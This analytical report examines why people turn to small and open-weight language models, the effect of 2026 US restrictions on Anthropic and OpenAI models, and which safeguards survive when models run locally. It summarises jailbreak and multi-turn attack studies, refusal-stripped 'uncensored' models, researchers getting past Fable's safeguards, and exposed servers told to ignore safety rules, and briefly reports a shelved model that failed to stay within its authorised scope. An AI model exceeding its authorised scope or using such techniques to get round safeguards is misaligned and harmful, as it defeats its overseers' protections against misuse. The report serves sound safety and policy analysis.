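A model on a phone doesn't have to wait for a network, but it runs on a much weaker chip than a model in a data centre. *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) measured how long three small models took to answer on a mobile device, using health data covering periods from a day to a month. *Less Is More* (2026) describes using small models in a mobile puzzle game, partly to write hints. *P/D-Device* (2025) and *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) give the time cloud services take to produce the first token.

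| Model | Where it ran | Measure | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mobile device | Whole answer | 0.37–0.47 seconds |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mobile device | Whole answer | Under 1.2 seconds for up to two weeks of data, 2.43 seconds for a month |
| Granite-3.3-2B | Mobile device | Whole answer | Up to 3.18 seconds |
| Model in the puzzle game | Pixel 7 Pro phone | Hint of about 50 tokens | 1–2 seconds |
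| Cloud model in *P/D-Device* | Server | First token | Hundreds of milliseconds |
| Cloud model in *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* | Server | First token | 2.5–3.0 seconds |

Both cloud studies found that the server responded faster than the device, and *P/D-Device* puts the on-device wait for a first token at several seconds or more. The two studies' timings are not directly comparable, since one is for a whole answer and the other for a first token. The psychiatric study also did not record its test phone or the state of the network. A phone seems to be faster only when the model is tiny and the job is short. In the puzzle game, a set of seven puzzles took over two minutes, including failed attempts, which was too slow for a waiting player.

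Reasoning makes responses even slower. Granite-3.3-2B produced about 34 tokens per second in the stress study, so a 3,000-token reasoning trace would take about a minute and a half. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running small models locally, calls a wait of over a minute prohibitive for a clinician who consults the model between patients. Reasoning would often help with the hard questions that small models get wrong, so users have to choose between speed and accuracy.

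Some developers combine a small local model with a larger cloud model. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) presents a 28-million-parameter model that writes the opening words of an answer while a cloud model prepares the rest. The small model produces its first token in 45 milliseconds. The user gets the speed of a local model, but the request still goes to the cloud, where the provider can log it.

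Without an internet connection, people can still use a local model but can't reach a cloud service. *HARISSA* lists offline use among the advantages of local models, along with lower energy use per query. None of the surveys discussed below reports how many people choose a small model for offline use.

### Data, tuning and independence

A local model can keep confidential material inside an organisation. *Can AI interview?* (2026) used a custom-built system for interviewing people by chat because participants tell personal stories in confidence. Sending those stories to a commercial provider would also require a formal data-processing agreement under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The data-centre operator Digital Realty has an internal chat tool based on open-weight models and never lets customer data into closed external ones, according to Infostart, a Hungarian news site citing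 the Financial Times.

Privacy is the motive that conflicts most directly with usage monitoring, because many customers don't want the developer to see their requests. Their reasons may be respectable, as with the interview researchers, but the developer loses the same records whether or not the customer has something to hide.

Organisations can also train open-weight models on their own material. AT&T, the American telecoms company, did this with Google's Gemma 4 because it found that most large models didn't know enough about telecoms, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*. People had downloaded the first version of the resulting model, OTel, around 28 million times. AT&T said small models are about as accurate as large ones within a given subject, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs 90% by Swapping Large Models for Small Ones*.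 The claim doesn't extend to overall ability, and AT&T has an interest in making it.

Some developers and users choose small models to avoid depending on a supplier. A supplier can change an online model without notice, which stops researchers from repeating a study exactly. One member of r/LocalLLaMA said such changes had broken existing workflows. A supplier can also raise prices or become a competitor. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear mentioned the risk that an AI lab might launch a rival product. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 nearly 200 American startups asked the Trump administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

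Having a copy of the weights prevents unannounced changes to the model, since nobody else can alter that copy. It helps less with price if the owner still rents the hardware.

### What companies do, and the reasons they give

AT&T's use of AI grew from about 8 billion tokens a day in 2025 to 45 billion in 2026. Mark Austin, a vice president in its data office, told Fierce Network that AT&T expected to send 25% to 40% of its tokens to open models in 2026 and was aiming for 65% to 70%. Infostart reports that the share is already about 40% and that AT&T aims to reach 70% within a year.

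Austin looks for applications that are more than a year old and still use closed models. He estimates that open models are six to ten months behind the frontier, so they should now be able to handle what those applications need. Open models account for about a quarter of AT&T's tokens. A router, a program that picks a model for each request, sends simpler work to cheaper models and harder work to premium ones. When AT&T used one for employees' queries, quality fell by 2%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. AT&T's own account, *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026), claims cost reductions of up to 90%.

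AT&T's percentages refer to open models, not all of which are small. Microsoft, which hosts part of the work, lists a 120-billion-parameter model among those AT&T used to build the second version of OTel. It also says that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, processed over 700 billion tokens a month for that project and helped save tens of millions of dollars compared with frontier models. This work ran in Microsoft's cloud, so AT&T chose a small model here without moving it to its own machines. Neither Austin nor Markus mentions refusals or limits on access as a reason.

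Few other companies seem to have gone as far. Kulp, who interviewed executives for the trade publication IT Brew in August 2026, calls open-weight models "far from the norm" in business outside some niches, with more use in highly regulated industries. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC said clients constantly asked about them because of rising AI bills, but he didn't yet see them used at scale. SmartBear was still testing whether they would save money. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, mostly used Anthropic and Amazon models and saw open ones as a possible hedge against price changes. The security company Tanium was further along, but it was evaluating Inkling, a large model.

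These interviews may seem to conflict with reports that open-weight models handle most of the traffic on some platforms. Part of the explanation is that even heavy use of cheap tokens adds up to little money. According to Capgemini, cheap tokens made up 72% of traffic but 27% of spending in September 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.

Two surveys rank the reasons, with opposite results on cost. They are Capgemini Research Institute's *Harnessing the value of AI* (2025) and a CoreWeave-sponsored survey described in the company's press release *Humatica Study Finds Two in Three Enterprises Now Depend on AI*.

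| Survey | Who answered | Question | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capgemini Research Institute, May–June 2025 | Leaders at 1,020 organisations with revenue above $1 billion that were at least exploring generative AI | Top reasons for adopting small language models | Ease of development 85%, cost 71%, ease of customisation 69% |
| CoreWeave | Business and investment leaders, apparently 30-odd interviewees | What would lead them to move a critical workload onto infrastructure they control | Intellectual property 73%, data security 55%, control and continuity 45%, cost 36% |

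Capgemini's survey is better evidence than CoreWeave's because it was about small models and had a large sample. But Capgemini published only the top three reasons, so privacy may have ranked just below them or much lower. CoreWeave asked about work that is too important for a company to lose, which makes people think of trade secrets before running costs. CoreWeave also sells computing infrastructure to companies that want to build their own AI.

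The difference probably reflects two kinds of user. AT&T moves easy work to open models to save money and keeps premium models for hard work. Kevin Cochrane of the cloud company Vultr predicts almost the reverse in Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* He expects businesses to use open models for their sensitive core, about a fifth of the total, and frontier services for the rest. A company that uses open models to save money would go back to a frontier service if the price fell far enough, but one that uses them for sensitive work might not.

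Two newer findings suggest that cost is the more common pressure. In Capgemini's November 2026 survey of 500 executives at large companies, 59% said that AI spending had significantly exceeded their expectations or budgets, by 24% on average. Reuters reported that nearly six in ten planned to use more open-weight models, but only 259 of the executives were asked about this, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). Half the respondents would keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the price. In France, Goodtech's *Souveraineté des données* (2026) reports that 64% of companies link their adoption of AI to data sovereignty and technological independence. That survey, by the IT company NTT DATA, combines the two motives in one figure and covers AI in general.

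### Models that users never chose

Many people have a small model because a manufacturer put it on their device. Google offers Gemini Nano in its Chrome browser and on Android phones. In 2024 Apple introduced an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters for its phones, tablets and computers, and Microsoft announced Phi Silica, with 3.3 billion, for a class of Windows laptops. App developers do the same on a smaller scale, and someone who plays a puzzle game may not know that it contains a model.

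When a phone comes with a small model built in, the manufacturer has chosen it for its own reasons. It doesn't have to pay a data centre to answer the requests that the phone handles, and it can advertise the feature as private. The number of devices that contain a small model is therefore almost no evidence of what users want, and it can't show that they left a frontier service.

However, default installation removes an obstacle to switching. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about scattered software and complicated installation, and one called the process a "usability nightmare". For one game developer, the model files alone were 1.6 to 3.9 GB each and took 10 to 30 minutes apiece to download. Phone owners avoid all of this when a model comes preinstalled, although the manufacturer chooses the model and can change it in an update.

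### Avoiding refusals

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that some people run their own models to escape safeguards. They analysed 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023 to January 2025, 55 of them about what openness means and why people adopt open models. Members called commercial models' safety filters "paternalistic" and wanted to set their own standards. Many used "uncensored" open models, which other members had retrained to refuse fewer requests, for uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play.

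The study groups motives into themes but doesn't count how many people hold each one. It lists refusals alongside privacy, reliability and low running costs, so it shows that refusals are a real motive but not how they rank against the others. The discussions end before the access restrictions of 2026, and people on a forum about local models are unlikely to be typical of AI users.

There is little sign that businesses choose small models to avoid blocked requests. Neither published ranking includes this motive, and the executives in Kulp's article talk about bills, regulated data and suppliers. Embarrassment alone doesn't explain its absence, because a bank whose security team keeps running into a filter has a respectable complaint it could make in public. If blocked requests were driving many companies away, some of these executives would probably have said so.

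Even so, the reasons people give probably understate how much restrictions matter. The surveys cover senior people at large companies, who have little reason to seek out an uncensored model, and someone planning a fraud is unlikely to tell a consultant about it. Respondents may also describe restrictions in other terms. A customer who left Anthropic because of its 30-day logging could truthfully have answered "privacy". Someone who fears losing access to a frontier model might answer "independence", and a developer whose harmless requests sometimes fail might answer "reliability".

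Survey rankings are also a poor guide to harm because they give every user the same weight. If one user in a thousand moved to a small model to misuse it, a survey of this size would not reliably detect such users, but they could account for most of the deliberate misuse.

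## Whether restricting frontier models moves use to smaller ones

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Use of cheap open-weight models rose sharply that year. Most of the rise on OpenRouter came before the restrictions, although some commentators credited them for it. The companies that gained are known mainly for large models, and the figures neither show nor rule out a move to small ones.

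### The June restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export control. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before giving any foreign national access (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models, including the slightly older Opus 4.8, stayed available.

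The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code that exploited a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own low-cost Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to gain from this finding, but if it is right, anyone who wanted this particular help could have got it from other models throughout the suspension.

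The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a stricter classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so the restriction moves some work to a less capable model. Anthropic runs that model too, so it loses no oversight.

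On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new models to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did so at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials. Press accounts describe more government control. Ghaffary and Eastland write that the administration approved the partners, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says it did so customer by customer. The limit covered the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra, and Luna, which costs a fifth as much as Sol, so a customer without approval couldn't switch to the cheapest version. OpenAI opened all three to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

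### Two series that seem to support the claim

The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The report says the restrictions sparked interest in open models. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music company, told AFP that losing Fable was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative.

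The second series comes from Vercel, an American cloud company whose AI Gateway also passes requests to many developers' models. Infostart reports that open-weight models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives shares of 11% for April and 29% for June, and Vercel's figure for July is 36%. The jump from July to August may partly come from a change in counting. Vercel's monthly shares include only four companies that serve their own open models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so a count of every open model on the gateway would be higher. Infostart doesn't say which method its figures use.

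Both trends began long before 12 June. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight developers' share of the traffic it tracked rose from almost nothing to more than half in the year to mid-April. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a daily tracker of the ten largest developers, shows closed models' share falling from 60% in March to 40% by mid-June.

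### The weeks around the order

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post using OpenRouter's data, gives each developer's weekly share of the text sent to models in June. The combined columns below are sums of its figures. The five Chinese developers are DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models).

| Week | Event | Anthropic | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | Five Chinese developers |
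| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–8 June | None | 19.1% | 33.0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June | Fable 5 launched on the 9th, withdrawn on the 12th | 20.7% | 32.3% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | Z.ai released GLM-5.2 | 17.7% | 29.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 June | GPT-5.6 preview began on the 26th | 17.6% | 29.4% | 65.8% |

The three American companies were already at 33.0% in the week before Fable came out, so the whole fall AFP reported had happened by then. They lost another 3.6 points by the end of the month. Even if the order caused all of that later loss, the loss would be small compared with the 22 points they had lost since January.

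The five Chinese developers' combined share fell by a percentage point over the month. GLM's share rose to 6.7%, but DeepSeek's fell from 28.9% to 22.1%. The post's headline finding, that GLM took Anthropic's share, is therefore hard to support, because GLM could just as well have taken its traffic from DeepSeek. The share that the American companies lost seems to have gone to developers the post doesn't list.

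The post gives GLM's share as zero in the first two weeks of June, but its own daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the total. It also says GLM-5.2 came out one day after the order, but it came out four days after.

Those four days help separate the effect of the order from that of the new model. GLM traffic did not rise as soon as Fable disappeared, as it should have if users had gone straight to Z.ai. It was 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, all below the earlier average. On Tuesday Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and traffic jumped to 262 billion, then to 600 billion on Wednesday, before settling at about 330 billion a day. The test is weak because two of the three low-traffic days fell on a weekend and some companies need weeks to change models, but the timing fits the new release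 much better than the order.

GLM-5.2 also cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, according to Vercel. The companies named in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) give cost as their motive for using Chinese models. The AI start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and Coinbase and Shopify adopted Chinese open models.

A later launch allows a rough comparison. Moonshot released Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on 16 July, when customers could use both Fable and GPT-5.6. Kimi's total volume on Vercel's gateway more than quadrupled that month, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vercel judged that most of the increase was new demand, because older Kimi models lost little traffic. Use of a strong open model can evidently grow quickly without restrictions on competing frontier models.

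Open-weight use kept growing after the controls ended, which could mean that the controls never mattered much or that they did lasting damage to trust. Fable's recovery is just as ambiguous. Its daily volume on the gateway returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel concludes that "the work returned; the customers were different," but the figures don't establish that Fable lost customers. If 100 teams tried Fable in June and 1,000 used it in July, all 100 could have come back and still made up only a tenth of the July total.

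Fable had also had little time to win users before the order. In its first four days, it received 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, an obvious replacement that remained available. A month after launch, it accounted for 6% of Anthropic tokens, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026). The sudden loss of such a new model was unlikely to change usage across the whole market.

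### Large models, small models and missing users

These series classify models by developer, licence or price, not by parameter count. The open-weight developers that gained most are known for very large models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and GLM-5.2 competes with Opus 4.8 on long programming jobs. A company that moved from Fable to one of these models changed its supplier and perhaps its safeguards, but it probably did not move to a small model.

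*Quantitative Analysis* mentions one small model, the 7-billion-parameter Fugu from the Japanese company Sakana AI, among the possible replacements for Fable. Fugu is a coordinator that directs other models, and the post doesn't treat it as a serious substitute.

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, comes closer to the question by comparing the models people use on OpenRouter with the best one. Between November 2025 and May 2026, about 84% of tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the week's leader. The share going to models near the leader fell from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen. Most use of this service was therefore already below the frontier before the government imposed any restrictions. Tunguz adds that more of the start-ups he invests in now default to smaller and fine-tuned models, which he attributes to price.

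The clearest growth in what is probably a small model was in GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 model. Vercel found that it accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added on the gateway in July. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone that month, so people were still buying from OpenAI, and buying more of its cheapest model as access to its best one widened.

Gateway data also doesn't capture the switch that worries people most. A developer who stops using Fable and downloads a model to a laptop disappears from OpenRouter's data. Tunguz points out that the data also excludes anyone who buys directly from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which makes closed models look less popular than they are. Vercel lets gateway customers change models by editing one line of code, so they probably react to prices, launches and government orders much faster than a bank with a long contract.

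Counting tokens exaggerates some changes too. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If each model did the same number of such jobs, GLM-5.2 would account for 72% of the tokens but half of the work. Spending figures have the opposite bias. Open models accounted for under 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June and 8.6% in July.

### How to isolate the effect

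A before-and-after comparison can't separate the order from everything else that happened in June. A better method compares users who lost something with similar users who didn't:

effect = (*A*<sub>after</sub> − *A*<sub>before</sub>) − (*U*<sub>after</sub> − *U*<sub>before</sub>)

Suppose the share of work that affected users give to small models outside the frontier developer's service rose from 4% to 9%, while the same share for unaffected users rose from 4% to 7%. Comparing affected users before and after the restriction gives an effect of 5 points. But the share also rose by 3 points among unaffected users, perhaps because of GLM-5.2 or lower prices, so the restriction accounts for only 2. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

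As written, the government's order would have suited the method well because it affected foreign users but not Americans. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, which removed that comparison. The remaining comparison is between teams that had started using Fable by 12 June and teams that hadn't.

These two groups differ, because people who try a model in its first four days are also likely to do the same with GLM-5.2. The researcher could limit the comparison to teams that had adopted earlier Anthropic models within a week or two of launch. Among those teams, chance would partly determine whether a team had tried Fable by the Friday of its launch week. The two groups should also have followed the same trend in the months before June, since otherwise the method would give the wrong answer.

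Fable's return on 1 July provides a second test, because if its absence had pushed teams to small models, some of those teams should have moved back. A third test is to compare the American Mythos partners that regained access on 26 June with the partners for which Anthropic was still negotiating access. The partners are a small group of vetted security organisations, though, so the result might not apply to anyone else.

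Vercel probably has most of the data, since it can already tell which teams used Fable in June and which in July. A comparison group is essential. Vercel's figures show that three in four of the larger teams shifted at least a tenth of their tokens between models from June to July, so a researcher who looked only at former Fable users would find plenty of switching whatever the cause. The researcher would also need to add the size of each open model to the gateway's records, and use a survey or software logs to find out who had started running models on their own machines.

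Even then, the method would underestimate the effect if the unaffected group also switched models. The order frightened people who had never used Fable, and some of them may have started looking for alternatives too. Oren Michels of the software company Barndoor AI told AFP that depending on one frontier model makes a product "a whole lot less reliable". The method would also measure only the response to a suspension of less than three weeks, and a company willing to wait that long might not wait a year.

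### What developers do when they hold a model back

Restrictions could also move use to smaller models if a developer that can't sell its best model sells a smaller one instead. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol.

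The sequence is consistent with restrictions moving use to smaller models, but doesn't establish it. OpenAI sells cheaper models whether or not it is holding one back. It announced Sol, Terra and Luna together as the GPT-5.6 range, and the government's request delayed all three. Infostart reports that OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper versions of their flagships in the same week, and interprets this as a sign of a price war with Chinese rivals. The causal claim would be stronger if there were evidence that OpenAI had brought GPT-6.1 Sol forward, or cut its price, after shelving Astra. Calling GPT-6.1 Sol "smaller" is also a guess, and in the GPT-5.6 range Sol was the most capable model.

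According to OpenAI, all three versions of GPT-5.6 had layered safeguards, but the settings varied with each model's capabilities, so Luna may have had lighter filters than Sol. If OpenAI runs GPT-6.1 Sol the same way, a customer who settles for that cheaper model instead of Astra remains under OpenAI's oversight.

Anthropic dealt with the risks of Mythos 5 differently: most customers got Fable, a more restricted version and not a smaller model.

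A frontier developer that sells small models may prevent some loss of oversight. Vercel notes that Anthropic has no models at the low-priced end of the market. Its cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, costs about two-thirds of the average price per token on Vercel's gateway, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth and DeepSeek's V4 Flash a sixteenth. A customer who wants to spend much less can stay with OpenAI but has to leave Anthropic. The same could happen to customers who lose access to a top model and need only a modest replacement.

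## Which safeguards remain when a model runs outside its developer's service

When a model runs outside its developer's service, it keeps its trained refusals, but whoever runs it controls the other five safeguards. The operator may be a hosting company, an employer, an operating-system maker or a person with a laptop.

### One request in four arrangements

Suppose someone asks a model to write an e-mail that pretends to come from a bank. On the developer's service, a filter may block the request or the model may refuse it. If both fail, the exchange can still appear in the logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's misuse investigators then work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

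A third-party host also receives the request, so it could do the same, but many hosts do much less. In *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics examined popular image-editing apps on Hugging Face in June 2026 and found signs of output moderation in 3% of them. Hugging Face's policies prohibit intimate images made without the subject's consent. The figure is for image editors and may not hold for text models.

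Some hosts sell the absence of refusals as a feature. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that Venice AI, the "permissionless" service mentioned earlier, commissioned a 24-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed. Venice puts the model's refusal rate at 2.2%. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one such model among 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025.

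When an employee uses a model that their company runs itself, the developer receives no data about the request. The company can still identify the employee through a work account, log the request and take disciplinary action. A router like AT&T's would be a convenient place to keep these logs.

When a model runs on a personal device, the request may never leave the machine. In that case, no outside company has a record of the model writing an e-mail, for example. Usually no outside company can control the model either. The main exception is a model built into the operating system, which the manufacturer can filter and update.

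| Safeguard | Developer's service | Third-party host | Company's own server | Personal device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | Yes, set by the developer | Yes, unless the host chooses a modified model | Yes, unless the company chooses a modified model | Yes, unless the user chooses a modified model |
| Filters | Developer | Host, if it adds them | Company, if it adds them | System maker for a built-in model, otherwise the app maker or user |
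| Identity checks | Developer | Host | Company, through work accounts | Usually none for the model itself |
| Logs | Developer | Host | Company | Usually none outside the device |
| Suspension | Developer | Host | Company | Usually none |
| Correction of a faulty model | Developer, for all customers at once | Host, when it installs a new version | Company, when it installs a new version | System maker for a built-in model, otherwise the app maker or user |

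The table covers open-weight models outside the developer's service. For a closed model on another company's cloud, such as Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the agreement between the two companies determines who can see the logs and who can block a customer.

### How well small models refuse

Trained refusals may be the only safeguard when a model runs on a laptop, and in many small models they are weak. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, designed to get around these refusals. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 open models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods that ranged from asking directly to steering a long conversation towards the harmful subject.

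Wang and colleagues tested 59 models, 22 of which gave harmful answers to direct questions more than half the time. Averaged over the jailbreaks, 36 models failed more than 40% of the time. Google's Gemma models and Microsoft's Phi-3 models did relatively well. Training methods and data explained the differences better than size did, but nearly all the models were tiny, so the study is weak evidence about how small models compare with large ones.

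Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, made that comparison with 12 models of up to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The table shows, for ten of the models, the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Parameters | Plain request | With jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
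| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 10.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8 | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 6.0 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 1.8 | 9.4 |

The jailbreaks seem to hurt small models far more, but much of that difference was there from the start. Pal compares the odds of a harmful answer,

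odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of requests that produced one. For the smallest Qwen model, the jailbreaks raised the odds from 0.13 to 2.42, or about 18 times. For the largest, they rose from 0.018 to 0.144, about eight times. Across all 12 models the increase was between 6 and 18 times. A test with plain requests therefore ranks models in roughly the right order but badly understates how often each one fails under attack.

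The small models in Pal's study failed on only 5% to 17% of plain requests, a much lower rate than many models in Wang and colleagues' study. Pal tested a few well-known models from large companies and used different questions, which probably explains most of the difference.

Size may not be the cause of the pattern in Pal's table. Pal ran the small models locally at 4 bits and the large ones through online services, so compression or the service could have affected the results. The grading program's labels also matched a human checker's least often for the models that failed most. Some of those models' answers were incoherent, so Pal tested the effect of assuming that the program had wrongly counted every incoherent answer as harmful. Under that assumption, small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still had an average failure rate of about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones.

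Other tests also find a modest advantage for large models, with big exceptions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, among 46 open-weight models, larger ones tended to commit fewer violations (rank correlation −0.36). Newer models also did better, and this effect was about as strong. Llama models did badly even at 70 billion parameters. Pal cites earlier work on models distilled from DeepSeek's, in which one automated attack succeeded more often against larger models, with a success rate of about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

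The clearest exception is *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study from the networking company Cisco in which Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models over several turns of conversation. The success rate was lowest, at 25.86%, against a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. It was highest, at 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2.

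Attacks spread over several turns can also get past the refusals of closed models. In a follow-up study, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models and found that the success rate of these attacks ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A frontier developer therefore has good reason not to rely on refusals alone.

These results are also somewhat old, since all of Pal's small models came out in 2024. The health-robot test suggests that newer models refuse more reliably.

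### Copies with the refusals removed

Somebody has probably published a version of the model that seldom refuses, so a user who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. Sokhansanj looked for such versions by searching model names, tags and descriptions on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unrestricted". As of 9 September 2025, the search matched 8,608 repositories (pages that store a model's files) from 1,303 accounts.

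The most common model size in Sokhansanj's dataset was about 8.1 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range graphics card. Smaller peaks occurred at about 3 billion and 13 billion. The dataset also includes larger models, but it is one of the few sources of evidence on lost safeguards in which most models are small.

The search terms also included "roleplay", but a role-play model may still have its refusals intact. 10a Labs, an American security company, ran a similar search and used GPT-5 to sort the results. Of 17,727 candidates, 12,360 were connected with the removal of safeguards, so counting every keyword match would have overstated the total by about 43%. This count covers January 2024 to early March 2026. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the entries.

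Both counts are of repositories, and many repositories contain the same model. 10a Labs found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Most of the rest were mixtures of several models.

New releases accelerated in late 2024 and appeared to slow in 2025, according to Sokhansanj. They then sped up again, with 10a Labs estimating that people published about 89 new originals a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterward. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the number of models carrying one common label for removed refusals had grown from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000.

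The 8,608 repositories of modified models had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for the unmodified version of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. Download counts don't measure the number of users, since one person may download a model several times or share it with others.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Larger modified models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. The test covered only 20 of the thousands of modified models and favoured the larger ones in each family, so the averages may not hold for the smallest.

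One of the five ordinary models, the 14-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek distilled from R1, complied with 39% of the prompts, while none of the other four complied with more than 18%. The students' lack of reinforcement learning may be the reason, but Sokhansanj didn't compare the student with the Qwen model it started from.

Compressed copies also make a model difficult to remove. If Hugging Face deletes an original, compressed versions may remain on other accounts and on Ollama, a program and model library for running AI locally. One account in 10a Labs' data held 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total, and has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Its disappearance doesn't affect copies that people had already downloaded or that other accounts had made.

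10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend these models, and classed 411 as explicitly malicious. The other three-quarters could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. An application on GitHub may have thousands of users or none, so these figures don't measure how much harm the applications cause.

### Servers open to the internet

Private use is hard to count because it normally leaves no trace outside the owner's machine. But some owners make their servers reachable from the internet, and researchers can scan for those. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

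Far fewer were online at any one time. More than a third of the servers appeared only once, while a persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. The survey is largely about small models, since models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, on 26% of servers, and 72% of the model versions that SentinelLABS recorded used 4-bit compression.

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the user's own machine. The scan missed everyone who kept that default, as well as other programs for running models. The scan cannot show how common self-hosting is or whether it grew in response to restrictions.

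An exposed server can have less oversight than an offline laptop. Strangers can send it requests without an account, at the owner's expense, and the owner may not know. Almost half of the servers offered models that can call outside tools, so a stranger might be able to do more than generate text. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions to ignore the model's safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scan covered only instructions that the servers made visible.

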